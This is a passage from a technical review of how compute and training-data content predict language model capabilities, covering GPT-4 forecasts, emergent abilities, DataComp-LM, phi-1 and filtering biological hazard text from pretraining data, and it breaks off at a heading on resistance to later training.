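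Averages over many benchmarks can hide the ability an auditor cares about. On the common scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ, with one unusually strong at coding and the other at vision. An auditor concerned about attacks on computer networks would need an efficiency estimate for that kind of task, which the table does not include.

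Scale is the hardest condition to meet because the developer wants the figure for a model that doesn't exist yet. Testing at several sizes is much more informative than testing at one because it shows whether the gain is rising, falling or flat. But a trend in small models may not continue in larger ones. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A forecast should therefore give a range for the gain at the planned size, and an auditor worried about missing a dangerous capability should use the upper end.

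Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, should be counted separately from other efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain if the compute that went into the larger model is excluded. Distillation also requires a more capable model to learn from. A developer's most capable new model has none, so applying the factor of 30 to it would greatly overstate its effective compute.

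## GPT-4 and the prediction of capabilities from compute

Apollo Research's claim that effective compute drives capability combines two relationships: more compute lowers a model's loss, and lower loss brings new abilities. Scaling laws describe the first relationship well within the range of the fit. Auditors want to forecast particular abilities, such as writing a working program, but researchers know much less about how a given loss translates into such abilities. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional method as fitting one curve from training compute to loss and another from loss to a benchmark score. Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the score forecast.

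### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known public forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A model as large as GPT-4 costs too much to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably as models grow, and used them on a series of much smaller models. It fitted a curve to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

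OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the pass rate approximately follows

−log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants from the fit. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Four of the others did almost as well, but GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems.

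Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI fitted the curve only to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore forecast the growth of an ability that the small models already had to a slight degree. The restriction to these problems matters to auditors because a dangerous ability may be more like the 15 problems OpenAI left out.

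On some tasks, OpenAI's larger models had done worse than its smaller ones. One was Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible based on its odds, regardless of the outcome. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

Outsiders had less information, since OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. One forecaster, who reviewed the results in *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, had estimated the model's loss and used it to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, an exam-like test. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The previous record was 75.2%, so the predicted improvement was only a little over a third of the actual one.

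### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which a score stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved abruptly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP, four or five times as much compute.

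Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how such a pattern can mislead even developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, also failed. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then beat chance without any major change of design.

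Wei and colleagues expected better training data to let some abilities appear with less compute, and they did not claim that each ability has a fixed compute threshold. They also warned that tests accepting only a perfect final answer could make steady improvement look like a jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a general explanation. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model succeeds only if it gets all ten right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If p is the probability of getting one step right, the probability of success is p¹⁰. Suppose also that the loss per step, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in training compute. The numbers are then:

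| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10²¹ | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10²² | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10²³ | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Accuracy per step rises with each increase in compute, but by less each time. Success on the whole task barely changes until 10²² FLOP and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would very probably score zero, so a developer who had tested only those two would see no sign of the ability.

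Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jump appeared when they counted only perfect answers and disappeared when they counted how many digits were wrong. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, came from two all-or-nothing scores, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice.

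If the explanation is right, some jumps are predictable. In the table, the negative logarithm of the success rate halves at every step, from 16 to 0.5, which is the same form as OpenAI's curve for HumanEval. A developer who had measured the success rate at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP could forecast the 61% success rate at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the model at 10²¹ FLOP succeeds only about once in 3,000 attempts, so measuring its success rate would take tens of thousands of attempts.

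Partial credit gives earlier warning, but it does not make the jump harmless. The all-or-nothing score is often the better measure of harm, because an attack on a computer network that stops at the ninth step has failed. In the example, a model goes from almost useless to succeeding a third of the time within two orders of magnitude of compute, regardless of how it is scored.

Some jumps in ability remain even under continuous measures of performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart, over the course of training. They scored the same answers by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct option, and by the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three stayed flat until the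 pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that learn addition and found two separate clusters of training runs, those that acquired the ability and those that didn't. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. In such cases, two runs with the same compute can differ in whether they have the ability.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. Its loss on the right answer has improved, yet it now picks the wrong one. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability moves among the wrong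 options, which can't be determined from the loss.

### Predicting one ability from others

Wei and colleagues often had only a handful of models per family, and with five data points a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got more data points by combining 77 public models from 21 families. Different families get different results from the same training compute, so the researchers first needed a common measure of capability.

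They took the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and used principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation among many scores. One quantity, roughly general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a family, general capability S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

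S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families and express how efficiently each family converts compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues could then state any model's capability as the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is effective compute in Apollo Research's sense, with Llama 2 as the baseline.

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach by fitting curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because the scores would otherwise have been too easy to predict. The curves were smooth, and the forecasts were accurate even when the smaller models scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from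 raw training compute were much worse. They also registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, again with good results.

The approach also worked for agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. Using results from weaker models, it closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks, and the predictions relied heavily on programming ability. However, the forecasts require the new model's scores on standard tests, which are available only after training. An auditor can use the forecasts to decide which further tests a finished model needs. Before training, the auditor has to predict the standard scores from compute, which works only within a family of models that share a training recipe.

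### When training data look like scale or better methods

Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions used in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. A developer may add question-and-answer text to pretraining, or choose datasets by how well models trained on them do on benchmarks. Both practices became more common in late 2023.

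They compared 56 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, which looks like rapid progress in training methods.

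Next they trained every model on the same practice examples before testing it. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared. As a check, they repeated the experiment with two groups of older models. Training only one group produced a gap about the same size as the original, and training the other group as well removed it.

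| Difference at equal pretraining compute, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The practice takes very little compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model, three passes through the 200 million tokens of mathematics take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 0.03% of the pretraining compute of the smallest Llama 2 model. On these two tests, gains that seemed to come from better methods came from training data content. An auditor who credited the newer models with a large gain in efficiency, and applied it to abilities that the practice did not cover, would have overestimated those abilities.

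Effects of data content can likewise be mistaken for effects of scale. Small models score at chance on MMLU and larger ones score above it, so the ability seems to require a certain amount of compute. With more training on the test format, models began to beat chance at smaller scales. The jump in scores gradually disappeared, even on MMLU, where changing the scoring metric had not removed it. Some small models had evidently learned the material but not the format, which larger models had picked up from ordinary text.

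Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found that newer models modestly improved the best score available at a given compute, so methods did make some progress. In the follow-up *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that giving models equal practice restores the link between loss and test performance. Even a model's loss before practice predicts its score afterwards.

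### How reliably abilities follow scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. As loss fell, scores on the other 28 declined, rose before declining, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear pattern.

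Small choices by the researchers could also reverse a result. On a question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two projects. Scores on one common-sense test improved steadily in one project but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing data from these two projects and accept that better techniques may make such forecasts reliable.

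*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that benchmark accuracy follows training compute predictably through a simple law that does not use loss. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because such laws hold under narrower conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes them as laws for a single training recipe, and cites later work that fits accuracy with two constants once models score above chance on a task. Such a curve can forecast how an ability that smaller models already show will grow in the developer's next model, but it cannot do so when every small model is guessing.

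Data content explains part of the remaining disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, draws on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. If the data differ, models with the same loss may have different capabilities. This supports Apollo Research's choice of two inputs, since effective compute can stand in for capability only when the content of the training data is fixed.

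*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits all tasks, and that average loss discards useful information about individual tokens. It instead uses a neural network, trained on the public training histories of other models, to predict later scores. Over 66 tasks, the network did 44% better on average than the usual S-shaped curves.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

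General capability is easier to relate to compute than performance on any single task. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses results from 59 benchmarks to place 264 models on one scale, with the same approach as Ho, Denain and colleagues. They estimate that a year of better methods adds about three quarters as much capability as a tenfold increase in compute, so an auditor who knows only a model's FLOP count can misjudge even its general capability.

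Individual benchmarks show the same trend with more scatter. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that ten times more compute was associated with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 17 more on hard competition mathematics. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. The comparison left out many of the best models because nobody outside the companies knew their training compute. The relationship may also be shifting. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

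A model with a high value on the index is more likely to score high on any one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. At a correlation of 0.73, the ranking on one benchmark leaves almost half of the variation in the other ranking unexplained.

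### What an auditor can infer from a compute figure

Suppose a developer plans to repeat its last training run with ten times the compute and the same kind of data. An auditor can forecast the loss fairly closely and expect a higher general level of capability. The auditor can also forecast the success rate on tasks that the developer's smaller models sometimes complete, provided the developer has made enough attempts to measure rare successes. If the developer also changes the data, forecasts based on loss become less reliable, and results from the earlier models may no longer apply.

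The compute figure is weak evidence of when a dangerous ability will appear if no smaller model has shown it. The ability might appear in the next training run or only after several more. Existing models might also need only a little training on the task to show it, as the older models did on MMLU. An auditor can check for that by training a small model on harmless tasks of the same kind before testing it, and by giving partial credit.

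Averages are also the wrong guide to what a determined user could get out of a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the highest performance attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, partly because post-training can substantially change a model's scores without changing that compute. This ceiling is safer for an auditor to use than a trend line, but it is estimated from existing models and may rise.

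Under Apollo Research's rule that audits should grow with the expected gain in capability, auditors can therefore use compute to set the overall amount of testing. But a small expected gain doesn't justify skipping the test for a particular dangerous ability, because a small gain in general capability may turn rare success on a ten-step task into frequent success.

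## Better training text at the same compute

Forecasts based on compute are most reliable when the next model trains on the same kind of text as the last one. To measure the effect of changing the text, researchers keep the training recipe and compute the same and vary only the dataset.

### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) introduced a public test bed for comparing training datasets. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and fixed a training recipe for each of five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Participants choose which text to keep, train a model on it with the recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Within a scale, every model has the same design and training compute, so large differences in score should come from the text. Li and colleagues could not repeat runs often enough to determine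 how much of the small differences is due to chance.

A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on web pages that simple rules had cleaned of spam and duplicates, scored 27.5 on Core, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Filtering further to keep only the pages that other pages were most likely to link to lowered the score to 26.1, while keeping those that a language model judged helpful raised it to 28.6. The best of the filters tested was a small text classifier that needed little compute and had been trained to tell good examples from random web pages. Keeping only the top 10% of pages by its ranking raised the score to 30.2.

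The examples of good text used to train a filter mattered more than the type of filter. Models with 6.9 billion parameters had a Core score of 35.7 when their training text was filtered by a classifier trained on Wikipedia, and 41.0 when the classifier was trained on answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Many of the tests consist of questions, so text that answers questions with explanations may simply be closer to what they measure.

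Li and colleagues called the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline and compared it with FineWeb-Edu, an earlier collection of educational web pages.

| Dataset (models of about 7 billion parameters) | Training tokens | Training compute | Core | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
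| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

DCLM-Baseline outperformed FineWeb-Edu on all three measures with half the compute. Using DCLM-Baseline instead also raised the smaller run's MMLU score from near chance (25%) to well above it, as practice on the test format had done for other small models.

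The paper's best-known figure comes from a longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used 6.6 times less training compute. Better text explains only part of this difference in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far past the point where extra tokens are the most efficient use of compute, and Li and colleagues had added code and mathematics to their data.

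Li and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into DCLM-Baseline. Removing the matches they found with MMLU raised the MMLU score from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gain. Their models were weaker at code and mathematics than at understanding language, which they attribute to having focused on language when they built the dataset.

### phi-1 and its exercises

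A year earlier, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had reported a much larger saving on a narrower task, writing short Python functions. Its model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens, which combined code that a classifier rated as educational with textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training made about eight passes through most of this material and used roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

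phi-1 solved 50.6% of the HumanEval programming problems. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt. By the 6ND formula, StarCoder had used more than 200 times as much compute, although this leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.5.

Filtering accounted for some of the gain. A version with 350 million parameters stalled at 12.2% on unfiltered code, even after about 200 billion tokens, but reached 17.7% on filtered code in less than half as many training steps. In the full-sized model, the biggest jump, from 29% to 51%, came from a final round of training on fewer than 180 million tokens of exercises. Each exercise described a Python function for the model to complete. HumanEval uses the same format, so an obvious objection is that the exercises trained phi-1 for the test.

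Gunasekar and colleagues looked for shared runs of 13 words and found only four, all coincidental. They then had a separate team write 50 unusual problems and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues present this as support for phi-1, but phi-1 led StarCoder by only one point on these problems, compared with 17 points on HumanEval.

They also removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. After the strictest removal, which took out 354,000 of 879,500 exercises, phi-1 solved 45.1% of HumanEval, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5%. The objection is partly right, because this lead came entirely from problems that had a close match among the original exercises. Of the 48 problems without one, the retrained phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder solved 15. On these unfamiliar problems, phi-1 still roughly matched a model with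 200 times its training compute, a large effect of data on one narrow ability. It remained poor at unusual Python libraries and at prompts with grammatical mistakes.

### Later gains, and what they cost

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every data selection method has a target, even if it is unstated. The researchers made the target explicit by ranking web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks. They trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Training on the selected text gave the same average score as training on DCLM-Baseline with 2.1 times less compute, and the same as training on the unfiltered pool with 4.7 times less.

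Models aimed at the ten benchmarks lost some of their broader abilities. Models aimed at 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. The gain is therefore partly general and partly specific to the chosen tests.

Curation has continued to improve since then. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model matched the score of its DCLM counterpart with 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 1.23 × 10²¹, a saving of 34%. The figure comes from the dataset's developers.

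It is less clear whether a data gain measured on small models will hold for a large one. In DataComp-LM, the scores of ten data selection methods at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.956 with their scores at 6.9 billion, so small tests usually identified the better dataset. But the best filtering threshold changes with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* recommends keeping the top 3% of text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³, though the 30% figure is extrapolated beyond the models trained. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) warns that the relative value of different kinds of text also shifts as datasets grow, so the mixture that looks best in a small experiment can be wrong for the full run.

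Curation also uses compute. *DataOrchestra* (2026) estimates this at 2 FLOP per parameter for every token that a language model reads or writes while cleaning the data. Suppose a filter with M parameters reads the whole pool and keeps one token in ten. To supply D training tokens, it must read 10D tokens, which takes 20MD FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on those D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. The two amounts are equal when M is 0.3N, so a filter about a third the size of the new model would double the total compute, unless the developer reuses the cleaned data for later models. The classifier in DataComp-LM was so small that it added very little compute.

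### How often a fact appears

Benchmark averages reveal little about which text produced which ability. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied this link in the simplest case, the recall of facts. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they used software that recognises names to count the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In a sample of 300 documents checked by hand, about 60% contained information relevant to the question.

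BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because people who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts.

To test whether relevant documents in the training data cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they sampled questions with different numbers of relevant documents and deleted all of those documents, about 30% of the dataset. Accuracy dropped considerably on questions that had many relevant documents in the original dataset, but hardly at all on questions that had few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. The second run was also 30% shorter, which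 made the model slightly worse in general, but that can't explain why the drop depended on the number of relevant documents.

A larger model recalls more, but adding parameters is a very inefficient substitute for relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolate the trend for BLOOM models and estimate that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, though they give 10¹⁵ in their introduction. Both figures are at least thousands of times larger than the largest model they tested, so they show only that scaling up is impractical for rare facts. Supplying a relevant paragraph in the prompt worked far better.

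### Documents that show a procedure

A model can solve an arithmetic problem that appears nowhere in its training data, so recall cannot explain all of its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that influenced such answers in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have taken too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate from a model's gradients how the probability of an answer would change if a given document counted for more or less in training. For each model, they estimated the influence of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems.

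The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers did appear elsewhere in the sample.

The influential documents for mathematics questions mostly showed how to solve the type of problem being asked. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope on 16 questions in the smaller model and on all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, but most of the factual questions had no such link. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much programming material, appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as its share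 of the data would predict.

The study covers only three kinds of simple mathematics and a small sample of the pretraining data, and it leaves out fine-tuning. Rare documents outside the sample might have mattered more, but Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and the same ones recurred across problems. If they are right, an auditor can estimate how well a model recalls a fact by searching the data for it, but a search for particular problems and answers would miss the text that teaches a model to solve them. It would also be hard to remove such an ability by deleting a few documents.

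### When better data count as effective compute

If better text halves the compute needed to reach a given score, it doubles effective compute on that score, just as a better algorithm would. On the tests in the table above, switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline at least doubled effective compute. An auditor who used a measured efficiency gain of this kind and then added a separate allowance for better data would count the same improvement twice.

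This accounting works as long as the baseline could eventually reach the same performance. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between acceleration, where curation only makes learning faster, and advancement, where it raises the best performance a model can attain. They argue that advancement is possible only if the original training text differs from the text or tasks the developer cares about. If the two already match, enough training on the original text will reach the same performance.

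They tested this with models of 160 million parameters and seven kinds of text, measuring perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). When the test text contained equal shares of each kind, training on equal shares gave a final perplexity of 19.71, and five methods for choosing better shares gave between 19.66 and 20.17. One method was 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead disappeared. They then left one kind of web text out of training and tested on that alone. Equal shares gave 49.2, the five methods gave between 40.2 and 41.1, and the advantage did not shrink with further training.

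A second experiment used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 5 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. Trained on all of them, the model averaged 17.2% on eight tests. Trained on only the 60% most useful for predicting a separate set of mathematics questions with worked answers, it averaged 31.3%. The average was only 17.5% when the same method selected text useful for predicting more web pages of the original kind.

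If a model trained on unselected pages levels off below 31.3%, no amount of compute would make up the difference, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Wang and colleagues prove that such permanent gains exist in a simplified mathematical model. For language models, they show only that the gains lasted up to the largest compute budgets they tried, which were small by commercial standards.

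Scaling laws can include the content of training data, but then they no longer produce a single total. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from model size N, the number of training tokens D, and the shares h of each kind of text. The best h depends on the text used to measure the loss, so each target needs its own fit. Some later laws surveyed in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also account for how two kinds of text can help or hinder each other.

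### One model with code and one without

Suppose that models A and B each have 7 billion parameters. A trains on 1 trillion tokens of general text that contain no code. B trains on the same text plus 250 billion tokens of code, so a fifth of its data is code. Assume for now that the code neither helps nor harms B's predictions of general text. Both models then reach the same loss on it, and with A's method as the baseline the figures are:

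| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 6ND | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.25 × 10²² FLOP |
| Algorithmic efficiency on general text | 1 | 0.8 |
| Effective compute on general text | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP |

B can probably write simple programs, and A almost certainly can't. B's effective compute on programming has no finite value when A is the baseline, because adding more text of the kind A was trained on would never add any code.

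Real web text usually contains a little code. If 10 billion of A's trillion tokens were code, A's method would need 25 trillion tokens to include as much code as B's data. Training a model of the same size on that many tokens would take 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If we crudely assume that programming ability depends only on how much code a model has read, B would have 25 times A's effective compute on programming and about the same effective compute on general text.

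Training on code can also affect a model's other abilities. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better than text-only models on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), pooling results from existing models, estimates that reasoning in ordinary language is best when code makes up 15 to 25% of the training data. When the total number of tokens is fixed, more code leaves less room for other text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore also tests mixtures that add code while keeping the amount of ordinary text constant, as in the example. Code can help after pretraining too. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on code, alone or mixed with ordinary text, gave the best results on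 every code-writing task but on only 64% of language tasks.

A developer who went from A to B would report no increase in effective compute on general text. A rule based on that figure alone would not require a new audit, even though the new model could program. Apollo Research's separate trigger for changes in training data would require one.

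## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

If adding code to the training data can teach a model to program, then removing text about weapons might prevent a dangerous ability without affecting the model's other abilities. Sharkey and colleagues recommended this kind of filtering in 2023. To test it, researchers train two models with the same design and compute, one on all the text and one on filtered text, and compare their scores on hazardous and ordinary subjects. If the filtered model scores lower only on hazardous subjects, training data content determines the dangerous ability separately from general ability.

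### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), most of them at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, ran this test in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The final 50 billion were half web text and half a mix of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. To keep the number of tokens equal, they trained the filtered models twice on a little of the text left after filtering.

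The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on risky topics in biology. All other documents stay in the dataset. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and discards every flagged document. Even the most compute-intensive version added only 0.83% to the training compute.

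O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, written so that the answers are harmless. Three other language models answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the four options, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 868. In a second version of the test, the model isn't shown the options together, and the researchers check which one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

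| | No filter | Term list throughout | Term list, then both stages for the final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed in the first phase | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in the final phase | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
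| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strictest filter brought the score down to chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, it removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General scores barely changed. The apparent improvement in the last column comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps.

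The filtered models' lower scores seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than less practice with biology questions in exam form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that equal practice could erase a large gap between models, so O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model the same practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

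An auditor who saw only the compute figures could not have told these models apart. The experiment supports Apollo Research's decision to treat content as a separate input, at least for factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities overall, because building a weapon also takes planning and laboratory skill, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

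### Resistance to later training

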